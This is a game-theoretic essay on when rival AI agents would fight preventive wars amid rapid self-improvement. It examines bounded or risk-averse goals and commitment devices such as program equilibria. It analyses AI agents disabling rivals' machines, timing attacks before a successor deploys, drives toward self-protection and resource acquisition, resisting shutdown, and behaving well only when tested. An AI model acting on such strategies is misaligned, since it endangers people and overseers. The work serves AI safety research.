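A small lead could become a large one if better AI systems helped their developer build the next ones faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from chatbots that wrote short snippets of code to agents that write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that its Claude models write 80 percent of its code, up from less than 5 percent before it released its coding tool.

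Such figures show that AI systems help with research, but not that the process can sustain itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws this distinction and notes that improving one component of a system does not necessarily improve the system's general ability to do research.

Cunningham and colleagues worked out what would make the process speed up without any further growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Better models help people find more efficient algorithms, which need less computing to reach a given level of capability, and those algorithms make the next models better. The strength of this loop is the product of three responses:

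- how much algorithmic efficiency grows when research effort grows
- how much research effort effectively grows when models improve
- how much models improve when algorithms become more efficient

Growth from the loop alone slows over time if the product is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the first response at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5 from the relationship between computing and index scores. Given these estimates, the loop sustains itself if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

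Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9 percent per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. Gains of 15 percent per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the productivity gain from each point to keep rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining growth in the near future.

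The threshold also affects the gap between rivals. Suppose R and D have the same staff and chips, and R is a few months ahead. If the product is below 1, whoever has the better algorithms grows more slowly, so the ratio of R's strength to D's shrinks. Above 1, the leader grows faster and the ratio increases. D may still reach each level the same number of months after R, but the same lag then means a larger ratio. If strength doubles every four months, a four-month lag makes R twice as strong as D and gives it a 0.67 chance of winning. If the doubling time then falls to one month, the same lag makes R sixteen times as strong and raises its chance to 0.94. Under Powell's assumptions, that rise of 0.27 is just enough for a very patient D to attack. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect that small gaps in technical skill could become large gaps in power if AI progress accelerated.

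Some evidence suggests that the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which one of its models made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Both figures come from developers reporting on their own products, and greater use of coding models is only indirect evidence of faster discovery.

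Independent tests have shown weaker results. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already heavily optimised, and The Decoder reports that the agents made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot helping with an apple harvest, because so far they have found mainly the easy improvements. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a board game on which models showed little sign of learning from repeated attempts.

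Forecasts of faster AI progress vary. In August 2025 experts gave a median 20 percent chance that AI progress, measured by growth in effective computing power, would be three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system might not speed up progress, because each further improvement could be harder to find.

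A temporary acceleration seems more likely than a permanent one, because AI systems may be good at improving only some of the algorithms a model needs. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that use equal amounts of computing. If AI reduces the computing needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. In the doubling example, doubling R's strength would raise its chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.46, which is not enough to make D attack if D gets the surplus in later bargaining.

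They also expect AI to progress fastest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and software. The wider economy might benefit little from this. But an agent trying to disable its rival's software could easily check whether an attack on a test copy had worked, so its power might grow quickly even if it remained poor at most other jobs.

### Computing power and copying

Computing power tends to favour whoever is already ahead. A developer with better models earns more, buys more chips and runs more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10 percent on the final training of its models. They also report that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs and only 1.5 times for small ones. An agent that stole its rival's best algorithm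 might therefore gain little without enough chips to take advantage of it.

New methods have nevertheless spread quickly, and no major developer stayed limited to models without extended reasoning. Only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) that scored higher than either of them. Models without extended reasoning gained 6 points a year. If D had been limited to them while R gained 14 points a year, the rough conversion suggests that R's chance of winning would have risen from 0.3 to 0.7 in 8 to 17 months.

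Open-weight models limit how far an agent can fall behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026. An agent using one would need roughly 3 to 11 times as much compute to match a rival using the best closed model. That disadvantage is large, but because it is fairly stable, it does not in itself shift power.

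Many agents also run on the same model, so an upgrade improves all of them at once. If R and D share a model, upgrading it changes p only to the extent that one of them has more computing power, better tools or access to more machines. Shared suppliers have a similar effect. When two developers buy the same new chips, both get faster, unless the manufacturer sells to one of them first.

A sudden jump could open a gap before any of this had time to close it. The largest rise in the record score since September 2024 was 6 points, when o1 came out that December, and Google passed o1 the following spring. But a broad index can hide larger jumps in particular skills. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself. In June, according to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the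 highest monthly figure before the model's release. A skill like that could change p considerably. But Anthropic's partners had used the model to fix flaws as well as find them, so it could either raise or lower the odds of a successful attack.

### Leads that do not last

The examples so far assume that R stays strong once it becomes strong. If the lead keeps changing hands, D may expect to regain it. Whether this makes D less likely to attack depends on what R could do while it is ahead.

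Suppose R could use its lead only to ask for better terms. Its chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, and will later fall back to 0.3. If D makes the offers, D keeps 0.44 of the prize per round while R is strong, and 0.76 once R is weak again. With δ at 0.95, D attacks only if R's lead will last 24 rounds or more, because with a shorter lead D does better to accept poor terms until the lead ends.

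If R could win a decisive fight during its lead, the expected reversal makes war more likely. Suppose the lead will last one round. R can expect 11.2 from fighting in that round, but at most 9.36 from keeping the peace, even if it gets the whole prize now and the surplus in every later round. R is now a declining agent too, so it attacks before its bargaining position weakens again. Knowing this, D attacks first, because attacking is worth 11.2 to it and waiting is worth at most 5.56.

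Frequent changes of lead are therefore reassuring only if a leader can't turn a short advantage into a permanent one. So far no developer has been able to shut out its competitors by having the best model for seven weeks. Agents that could seize or disable each other's machines within hours might be able to shut out their rivals in that time. Advance planning would increase the risk, since an agent could prepare an attack long before it took the lead and carry it out on the first day.

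### When R is vulnerable

If progress comes in steps, R is easiest to stop just before a step. A stronger successor may exist for months before it is in general use. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. An agent that expected to fall behind when such a successor took over its rival's work would know roughly how long it had to act. As in the sudden-jump case in the previous section, it could keep the peace until shortly before deployment and then attack.

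The successor would also be easier to destroy at that point. While a developer is training or testing a model, its files may be on a few well-protected systems. After deployment, copies may be running in many data centres, with backups elsewhere. R's window of vulnerability might therefore close within days of a release, even if its abilities had not changed since training ended. A similar window could open before R gets access to a large new data centre or uses a new research method at full scale. If R could hide these preparations, D might not notice the window until it had closed.

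Fast growth shortens all these windows. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Goldstein quotes, observed that a rapid shift leaves the declining side less time to build strength, find allies or reach an agreement with its rival. He also thought the motive for preventive war was much weaker when the rising side has limited room to grow. A brief spurt of progress in one kind of algorithm would therefore threaten D less, provided D could tell that it would end.

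A successor also may not share its predecessor's goals. If it doesn't, the agent with the most to lose may be the current leader, because its own developer is about to replace it with a stronger one. On the index, developers have replaced their own leading agent more often than they have overtaken each other.

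## Do bounded goals remove the motive to attack?

In the models so far, R and D always want more. Agents that want only a limited amount might seem to have no reason to fight over the rest. Whether they would in fact keep the peace depends on what sort of limit their wants have and on which agent has it. There are at least four sorts:

- A fixed share of the prize satisfies the agent fully. This is a bounded goal in the strict sense.
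- Returns diminish. The agent always wants more, but each addition matters less to it than the one before.
- The agent dislikes risk and would give up something on average to avoid a gamble.
- The goal has an end date, after which the agent does not care what happens.

Diminishing returns already make an agent wary of gambling with resources. If a quarter of the prize is worth half as much to it as the whole, it will prefer a guaranteed 40% of the prize to a 50% chance of getting all of it. But an agent can also dislike gambles because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes, even if its returns don't diminish.

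The theory of war already covers some of this. Powell notes that Fearon's model of bargaining over territory allows for states that dislike risk. The figures below come from adding limited wants to Powell's version of the model of shifting power, and are not taken from Powell or Fearon. As before, R's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7, a fight destroys a fifth of the prize, and δ is 0.95.

### A share that is enough

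Suppose R has the bounded goal. Once R is strong, it takes a share r of the prize in every round and wants no more. D gets the whole prize in the first round and 1 − r in each later round, so peace is worth 1 + 19(1 − r) to D. An attack is worth 11.2, so D attacks only if r is more than about 0.46. If R wanted 0.3, peace would be worth 14.3 to D, and D would have no reason to attack even if R were about to become certain of winning.

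D has to know that R is modest, though. Suppose D suspects that R wants everything and would later dictate terms that left D with 0.24. If D thinks the chance of this is more than about 35 percent, it attacks. Unless R can prove what it wants, D may then destroy an agent that would have left it alone.

R's total demand may also grow as it copies itself. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal published by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes copies that care equally about resources going to any of them from copies that care only about their own. If each copy cares only about its own resources and needs a tenth of the prize, three copies want 0.3 in total, but five want 0.5, which is more than D will tolerate.

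Now suppose that D has the bounded goal and needs 0.3, while R wants as much as it can get. A round counts as 1 if D gets all it needs and as a half if it gets half of what it needs. If D attacks, it wins with probability 0.7 and then has all it needs, so attacking is worth 14. Peace could be worth the full 20. R could secure 0.56 per round by fighting after the shift, so it can credibly leave D up to 0.44, more than the 0.3 D needs.

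D would keep the peace even if it expected less than it wants, as long as it expected at least 0.21 of the prize in each later round. With unlimited wants, it would require at least 0.54. So there are many settlements that D would prefer over war and that R would have no reason to break.

But R may not choose one of them. If R makes the later demands, it will leave D only what D could get by fighting. Fighting would give D a 0.3 chance of being satisfied, which R can match by giving it 0.09 of the prize. Peace is then worth 6.7 to D, and it attacks. A rise of about 0.016 in R's chance of winning would be enough to make D attack, compared with 0.029 if D had unlimited wants. The bounded D attacks over a slightly smaller rise because it doesn't mind the destruction, since a victory would still leave it 0.8 of the prize and it needs only 0.3.

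D does better if its need is rigid. Suppose it would stop running for good if it ever had less than 0.3. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) similarly treats running out of resources as a state from which an agent cannot return. An ordinary D cannot commit to standing firm, but this one would fight over an offer of 0.29, even at poor odds, because it would have nothing to lose. R knows this and leaves it 0.3, since keeping 0.7 in peace is better than the 0.56 R could expect from a fight. D therefore has no reason to attack early.

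Most agents probably have more than one goal, and some of these goals may have no limit. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a person who wants only so much oxygen but would never stop wanting to improve the world. By this argument, an AI with many satisfiable goals and one insatiable goal would still want all the resources it could get.

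That is right about how much the agent would take, but it may greatly overstate how much it would fight to get. Suppose R puts nine tenths of its weight on having 0.3 of the prize and one tenth on having as much as possible. If D makes the later offers, R will accept 0.22 rather than risk losing everything in a fight, so D can easily keep the peace. If R makes the demands instead, it will take 0.76, just as it would if it cared only about getting more, because D will by then give up the extra without a fight. D therefore attacks beforehand to avoid those terms. A weak but unlimited desire for more can thus cause a war, even though R would never have thought it worth starting one.

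### Diminishing returns and dislike of risk

Suppose instead that D's satisfaction is the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the prize is half as good as the whole. Attacking is then worth 12.5 to D, but peace is worth up to 13.6 if D makes the later offers. D no longer attacks, because the last fifth or so of the prize isn't worth the risk of ending up with nothing.

If only R has these preferences, it will accept 0.39 after the shift instead of 0.56. Peace is then worth up to 12.6 to D, and D again does not attack.

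To isolate the effect of disliking risk, suppose an agent values each unit of the prize equally but squares its chance of winning, so it treats 0.7 as 0.49. An attack is then worth only 7.8 to D, while peace is worth up to 9.4. The table shows the smallest rise in R's chance of winning, from 0.3, that would lead D to attack.

| Whose wants are limited, and how | D makes the later offers | R makes the later demands |
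|---|---|---|
| Neither agent's | 0.28 | 0.029 |
| R wants at most 0.4 | No rise is enough | No rise is enough |
| R has diminishing returns | 0.46 | 0.029 |
| R dislikes risk | 0.46 | 0.029 |
| D needs only 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.016 |
| D has diminishing returns | 0.49 | 0.022 |
| D dislikes risk | 0.50 | 0.029 |

Every one of these limits helps when D makes the later offers, but only a firm limit on what R wants helps much when R makes the demands. A cautious D is reluctant to attack now, but it foresees that it will be just as reluctant to fight later and that R can use this to offer it less.

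Liking risk does not rule out a settlement either. Powell notes that his argument about lotteries also covers agents who enjoy gambling, so their obstacle to settling is again a commitment problem.

*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends that developers deliberately train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that people could pay them not to rebel. Its main example is an AI whose satisfaction from w dollars is

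u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility can never exceed 1, however rich it becomes. Suppose the AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If it thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will pay it for cooperating, an offer of about $394 is enough for it to cooperate. A trillion dollars is hardly any better to it than a thousand, so it mostly compares the two probabilities.

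This comparison works less well for D. With a 0.7 chance of winning a fight, D would settle for about $271 if it thought R was 75 percent likely to pay. If it thought R was only 65 percent likely to pay, no sum would be large enough. D's small need reduces the sum it would accept, but that may not help much, because D's whole problem is that it cannot rely on R's promise, and a smaller need does not make that promise more reliable.

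Extreme risk aversion can also encourage theft. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI that was too risk-averse would choose a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 over a 51 percent chance of getting $394 honestly. Among AI agents, this might mean few wars but many raids on poorly defended machines.

*Risk-Averse AIs* argues that if an agent with the function above rejects each bet in a series on its own, it will also reject the series as a whole. People who dislike a single bet, by contrast, often accept a hundred independent bets of the same kind, because the wins and losses tend to even out. A capable agent with many copies could otherwise use the same reasoning to get around its odd preferences. Ruling out that reasoning seems to be a real advantage of the function, although actual AI systems would follow the formula only roughly.

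### Goals with an end date

An end date helps in a way the other limits do not, because once the date has passed, the agent has no reason to break a promise to hand everything over. Suppose D cares only about the first 12 rounds. It can keep the whole prize for those rounds and then leave it to R. Even if R becomes strong before then, R does better to wait than to fight, since waiting only delays the prize. If D's goal lasts longer than 12 rounds, D has to start sharing, and it attacks if the goal has 36 or more rounds to run.

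If R makes the demands, however, it doesn't need to wait. D then attacks even if its goal lasts only three rounds.

An end date on R's goal removes D's motive to attack more reliably. If R will lose interest after a certain time, D can wait and then regain the whole prize. When D makes the offers, it does better to wait than to attack if R's period of strength lasts up to 34 rounds. Even if R takes everything in every round, waiting is better for up to 12 rounds.

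Steep discounting has a similar effect without a fixed date. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) concludes that only agents that care enough about the future have a reason to confront the people who might shut them down. Short-sighted agents would not sacrifice present reward to do so. In an online discussion titled *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs*, a contributor proposed giving AI systems a small, short-sighted goal. The AI would want a tungsten cube to stay on a particular desk, with a discount rate of 21 percent a year, so that half of the value it could ever get would come in the first three years. Even with unlimited wants, an agent with this discount rate would attack only if R's chance of winning were going to rise from 0.3 to 0.7 within about a year.

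It may be hard to keep an agent short-sighted. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on work done mostly by Carl Shulman, Salamon imagined an AI that cared so much about the next second's reward that it never planned an escape. She noted that if a clock measured those seconds, the AI might tamper with the clock. An end date could fail in the same way. It could also fail if a developer gave the agent a new task when the old one finished, since R's earlier promise to stop would not bind R once it had the new task.

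### Two satisfied agents and one balance of power

If both agents have bounded goals and the prize is large enough to meet both their needs, they have no conflict over how to divide it. Suppose R and D each need 0.4 of the prize. A fifth is left over, and even if R could dictate terms, it would have no use for D's share, so under the model's assumptions D has nothing to fear.

The model leaves out future changes that neither agent can foresee, though. D needs its 0.4 next year as well, but by then R's goals might have changed, a successor might have replaced R, or someone might have stolen R and used it for something else. So D also wants to be *able* to keep its share, which depends on its strength relative to R.

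Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gave the classic argument that modest goals are not enough: sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone designs them not to, even if their goals are harmless. An agent can always use more resources for protection, such as the extra hardware and backups mentioned in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines an AI that wants only to paint one car red, and then uses whatever resources it can get to make sure the car is red and to build defences around it.

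Extra hardware can make both agents safer from accidents, but it can't give both better odds against each other. If D wants a 90 percent chance of winning any fight with R, then R can have at most a 10 percent chance, however much computing power is available. Two agents with the same harmless wish for security therefore have opposed aims. Hammond and colleagues argue more broadly that aligning each AI system with the people it serves is not enough if the systems cannot also cooperate with one another.

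The conflict is not inevitable, because an agent's odds of winning may depend on who attacks. If the defender would win nine fights in ten, whichever agent it was, both could feel fairly safe at once. Backups that a rival cannot reach would have much the same effect. The wish for security is most dangerous when the attacker is more likely to win.

A satisfied agent may also care a lot about small risks, because it has so much to lose. Suppose D has everything it needs, but in each round there is a small chance that R will destroy it. D could attack instead, with a 0.7 chance of winning and being safe from then on. At δ = 0.95, D attacks if the risk is more than about 2.3 percent per round. The threshold falls to 0.43 percent at δ = 0.99 and 0.04 percent at δ = 0.999. It falls because small risks add up over the long future D expects, so D can have a motive to attack without being greedy.

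This may be the best argument that bounded agents would fight, but it assumes the attack would make D safe. If other agents could take R's place, defeating R would reduce the danger much less. D might have to defeat all of them and then prevent anyone from building more, and its chance of managing that would presumably be well below 0.7. A satisfied agent would have to be very sure of success before it gave up a comfortable position.

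### When defence costs more than war

The need to keep spending on defence can cause a war even if nobody's power is changing and deterrence works perfectly. The models above include the losses from fighting but leave out the resources needed to stay ready for a fight. Powell includes these by making each state divide its resources between consumption and defence in every round. If either state cut its defences, the other would attack, but a state that wins a war can stop spending on defence altogether.

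If two agents each hold 0.5 of the prize and spend 0.1 on defence in every round, each is left with 0.4. If one of them attacks with a 0.55 chance of winning, and the fight destroys a fifth of the prize, it can expect 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 per round afterwards. A patient agent would therefore rather attack, even if it doesn't expect its rival to grow and trusts its own defences to hold.

In general, for very patient agents, Powell finds that at least one side prefers war if

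d < m_R + m_D

where m_R and m_D are what the two agents spend on defence in each round. Any advantage in attacking makes war more likely still. In the example, the agents spend 0.2 between them, the same as the cost of fighting, so the small advantage in attacking decides the matter. If an attack would destroy only 1 percent of the prize, even light defences would cost more than a war.

Powell illustrates this with a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but worried that the cost of doing so indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations required starting a war at the best available moment.

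This is still a commitment problem. If both agents could promise never to attack, they could stop spending on defence and share the savings. Without such a promise, either would be foolish to disarm first.

Bounded goals weaken the motive to attack to avoid the burden of defence. An agent that holds 0.5 and needs 0.4 can devote 0.1 to defence and still meet its need. It prefers a 0.55 chance of satisfaction through war only if defence takes more than 0.28 per round, whereas an agent with unlimited wants would attack once defence took more than 0.06. Defence would therefore have to use up everything an agent with bounded goals can spare, and a good part of what it needs, before the agent preferred war.

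Fast improvement could push these costs up that far. If R keeps finding new ways to break into D's machines, D has to keep paying for new defences, and R may have to as well if D can copy its methods. An agent in this position might attack because it saw no end to the spending, even though it could always afford another round of defence.

### Would such agents settle in practice?

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) replied to Omohundro that the wish for resources does not by itself lead to conflict. He argued that whether an AI attacks depends on how it values cooperation compared with a successful attack and a failed one. If people could not make AI systems reliably safe, they might still reduce the danger by building systems whose demands took few resources to satisfy, and by credibly promising to satisfy them.

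Salamon suggested that many possible goals would fit this description. She considered AIs that want copies of some genome, up to a maximum number. If the maximum is small, the AI prefers a trillionth of the universe for certain to a 10 percent chance of all of it. If the maximum is about as many as the universe could hold, the AI prefers the gamble. But if the maximum is far higher, the AI may again be cautious. Its best hope would be some strange discovery in physics that gave access to vastly more resources, and owning ten times as much of the universe would not make it ten times as likely to find one.

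It is hard to know how much weight to put on this, since nobody can sample the goals of future AI systems. Some existing tendencies do look easy to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score for its work. Developers could give it the score, as long as they did not catch it doing anything dangerous. The post compares this with feeding people so that they don't have to steal.

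The comparison also suggests how the approach could fail, since people who hate their government may have more time to plan a rebellion once they have eaten. Similarly, if nine tenths of an AI's unintended motivation takes few resources to satisfy and one tenth is ambitious, satisfying the larger part may leave the ambitious tenth to determine what the AI does. Redwood Research adds that the satisfied part would still make the AI more afraid of getting caught.

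It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. In two trials reported in the post, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice of two rewards and generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one trial and refused both options in the other. Its denial may have been true, but a similar answer from R would do little to reassure D.

Developers might be able to train the right preferences instead. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid risk in low-stakes gambles and tested whether it also avoided risk when the stakes were astronomical. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes the result as substantial but imperfect generalisation. This is encouraging, but choosing between described gambles is very different from having a real opportunity to disable a rival.

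*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training models on twelve variants of a document describing a cautious character increased their preference for short-term reward as a side effect. The paper advises against relying on such training as a safety measure until people understand the connection better. Short-sightedness might reduce the risk of preventive conflict, but a developer that wanted useful long-term work from its agents would have a reason to train it out.

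The agents that grow fastest may also have the most ambitious goals, because an agent that wants a great deal will take more risks and commit more resources to becoming stronger than one that needs only a little. If so, R is likely to be more ambitious than D, and D more easily satisfied. Who makes the later offers matters more in that case than in any other in the table.

The proposals above also differ from a settlement between rivals because the payer is a developer or a government, which can build up a record of keeping its word and may be subject to courts. Both *Risk-Averse AIs* and Salamon accept that the arrangement fails once the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. D has to compare those two prospects from the start, and it would have to rely on payment from R, which will have less to fear from breaking its word each time it improves.

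## Could AI agents bind themselves to future restraint?

In these models, D attacks only because R cannot make a promise that D has reason to believe. States have no easy way around this, since no government can show another what it will want in ten years. But an AI agent could perhaps let a rival read its code, rewrite itself so that it could no longer break its promises, or hand its resources to a new agent that both sides had designed. If R could do any of these things while it was still weak, D would have no reason to attack, however large the coming shift in power.

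The most serious objection to the argument is that AI agents might be able to bind themselves to future restraint, and R would gain a great deal if it could. In the main example, where R's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7, an attack leaves R with 4.8 on average and D with 11.2. A believable promise that gave D the same 11.2 would leave R with 8.8.

### What R would have to promise

D fears the terms R will set later, so R has to promise to limit what it takes. If D gets the whole prize in the first round, it needs about 0.54 in every later round to do as well as it would by attacking, so R must never take more than about 0.46. Once R is strong, it will be tempted to break this promise in every round, because it could get 0.56 by fighting, or 0.76 if it made the demands.

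The promise can be temporary if it is generous enough while it lasts. The table shows how many rounds it must cover after the first.

| Share that R guarantees to D | Rounds needed if D makes the offers afterwards | Rounds needed if R makes the demands afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The whole prize | 4 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 19 | 34 |
| 0.54 | 68 | 89 |

R would prefer making any of these promises to being attacked. But the rule enforcing the promise would have to cover every copy of R and anything R built, because a successor free to demand 0.76 would make R's own restraint worthless. It would also have to prohibit indirect ways of taking more, such as buying up the electricity that D's machines run on. D would have to check that the rule includes all this, that it really controls what R does, and that nobody, including R's developer, can remove it too soon.

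D doesn't have to promise anything in return. Once R is strong, D can expect only 0.24 per round from a fight, so it has no reason to start one while R keeps its promise.

### Programs that read each other

A first-strike advantage is harder to deal with, because both agents have to hold back. In the earlier example, R would win with probability 0.45 if it struck first and 0.15 if it struck second. Suppose the agents have agreed on 0.33 for R and 0.67 for D, and that R would win with probability 0.3 if both struck at once. The first number in each cell is R's payoff.

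| | D holds back | D strikes |
|---|---|---|
| R holds back | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.12, 0.68 |
| R strikes | 0.36, 0.44 | 0.24, 0.56 |

The agents face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by striking, whatever the other does, but both would rather hold back together than strike together. A one-sided promise doesn't help, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes. If R binds itself to hold back, D strikes and gets 0.68.

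The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a solution in 2004, later described in a research agenda by the Effective Altruism Foundation. Each player submits a program to act on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code. R and D could both submit a program that holds back if the other program is identical to it and strikes otherwise. Since the programs match, both hold back. If D submits anything else, R's program strikes, and D gets at most 0.56 instead of 0.67. R would also lose by switching. This pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* because neither player can gain by changing only its own program.

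The promise here is a *conditional commitment*, a binding rule to act in a given way if the other party is verifiably bound to act in a matching way. Two such rules can be impossible to satisfy together. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The paper's remedy is to make each commitment depend on the text of the other commitment, not on the resulting action. Tennenholtz's program meets this requirement because it only compares code.

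Kalai and colleagues then proved that, for any two-player game in which both players have full information about the game, there is a set of conditional commitments with which they can reach any individually rational outcome in equilibrium, including all the efficient ones. An outcome is individually rational if it gives each player at least the payoff that the other cannot stop it from getting. Either player can decline to make a commitment.

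Suppose R and D can also write the division of the prize into their programs. Neither can stop the other from fighting, so R must get at least 0.24 and D at least 0.56. By the theorem, R and D can then reach any split that gives R between 0.24 and 0.44. This restores the full bargaining range of the one-round model, which the first-strike advantage had eliminated.

The result also covers indivisible prizes, because the players can use a jointly controlled lottery. Powell worried that the loser of a lottery could still fight, but a commitment made before the draw removes that option.

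The theorem helps with a shift in power only if the program that R chooses in the first round still controls R in every later round. Kalai and colleagues describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and they do not claim that anyone could build such a program.

Tennenholtz's program would be risky to use, because one extra space in D's code would be enough to start a fight. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria of this kind very brittle. They instead study programs that run each other, so that two programs that behave alike get the same treatment. A simple version by Oesterheld holds back with some small probability, and otherwise runs the other program to see how it would respond and copies that response. If that probability is one in a hundred, two such programs run each other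 about a hundred times on average before the chain stops. The last one holds back, so all the earlier ones do too.

### Showing a promise without showing a weakness

The theorem of Kalai and colleagues assumes that the players have no private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton drop this assumption in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). In their main example, two countries are about to fight over territory, and the first does not know whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors in to see its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Without knowing the weak point, the first country would not risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. So if the second country is strong, it keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war if the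 first thinks a strong army is unlikely enough.

Conditional disclosure would solve this problem. The second country would open itself to inspection only if the first had already bound itself to settle and not to exploit what it learned. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players who can make both their actions and their disclosures conditional in this way can reach any efficient outcome, provided that each player, given what it privately knows, does at least as well as it would if the others were trying to punish it.

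In the main example, R and D have no secrets, and D attacks anyway. But to prove it would keep its promise, R would have to let D inspect it while D could still defeat it. If the inspection revealed flaws that raised D's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8, an attack would be worth 12.8 to D, and R would have to guarantee D 0.62 in every later round instead of 0.54.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code, work out what each side had bound itself to do, and report only that. If a copy tried to send out anything the other side had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents. Both agents would have to trust the box, but it would not make decisions for them.

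### A successor that serves both

R and D could also merge by building a new agent, giving it all their resources, and having it pursue a mix of their goals. R would then have no power of its own to use in later bargaining.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, asked how much weight such an agent should give to each of its owners. If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights can stay fixed. If they disagree about what will happen, both expect to do better when the weights change. Suppose Alice is 90 percent sure a cake will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. Half the cake is worth 20 to each, and the whole is worth 30. A robot that always halves the cake gives each of them 20, but each expects an average of 27 from a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green.

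Critch and Russell proved that this holds in general. The joint agent has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had given to what the agent has since observed. Otherwise, one owner could do better without the other doing worse. Suppose R starts with a weight of 0.3 and D with 0.7, and that R puts the chance of some breakthrough at 0.8 while D puts it at 0.4. If the breakthrough comes, R's weight rises to 0.46. If it doesn't, R's weight falls to 0.125. A few surprises could leave one side with very little weight. If five events happened that R had thought twice as likely as D had, D's weight would fall from 0.7 to 0.07.

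R and D share a forecast in the main example, so this problem would not arise. If their forecasts differed, both might gladly sign such an agreement, and one would later want to get out of it. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could help only if the owners remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. They also point out that the owners usually still exist alongside the agent, which their model leaves out. If R kept some machines of its own and went on improving, it could demand better terms from the joint agent, just as it could have from D. To prevent this, R would have to give up its ability to act alone, and D would have to be able to tell that R had done so.

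### Does the code that D reads control R?

All these methods work only if what D inspects determines what R does. The Effective Altruism Foundation's agenda illustrates the problem with two robots that each choose an action by pressing a button. Even if each robot has read the other's program, it does not know that the program's output will move the other's finger. The agenda calls this a credibility gap. R could give D a genuine copy of one agent while running a thousand others without the rule.

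A copy might also behave well only because it can tell that someone is testing it. A program that could detect that it was in a simulation could cooperate there and then defect in the real game, so DiGiovanni and Clifton designed their programs to have no information about how deep they are in the chain of programs running each other.

Neural networks make inspection harder still, because a promise may be spread over a vast number of learned parameters rather than written in any line of code. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that separately trained agents would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* likewise warns that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that two agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. A data centre that both agents trusted could certify which program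 was running, but it would then be partly filling the role of the enforcer that the agents lack.

D does not need to be certain, though. Suppose R promises D 0.7 in every later round, which is worth 14.3 to D in total if R keeps its word. If the promise proves worthless, D gets 9.36 if it makes the later offers and 5.56 if R makes the demands. D will hold back if it is at least 37 percent sure of the promise in the first case and 65 percent sure in the second. R can therefore make up for some distrust by promising more. This possibility seems to deserve more attention than it usually gets, because the formal results mostly treat a commitment as either fully credible or absent.

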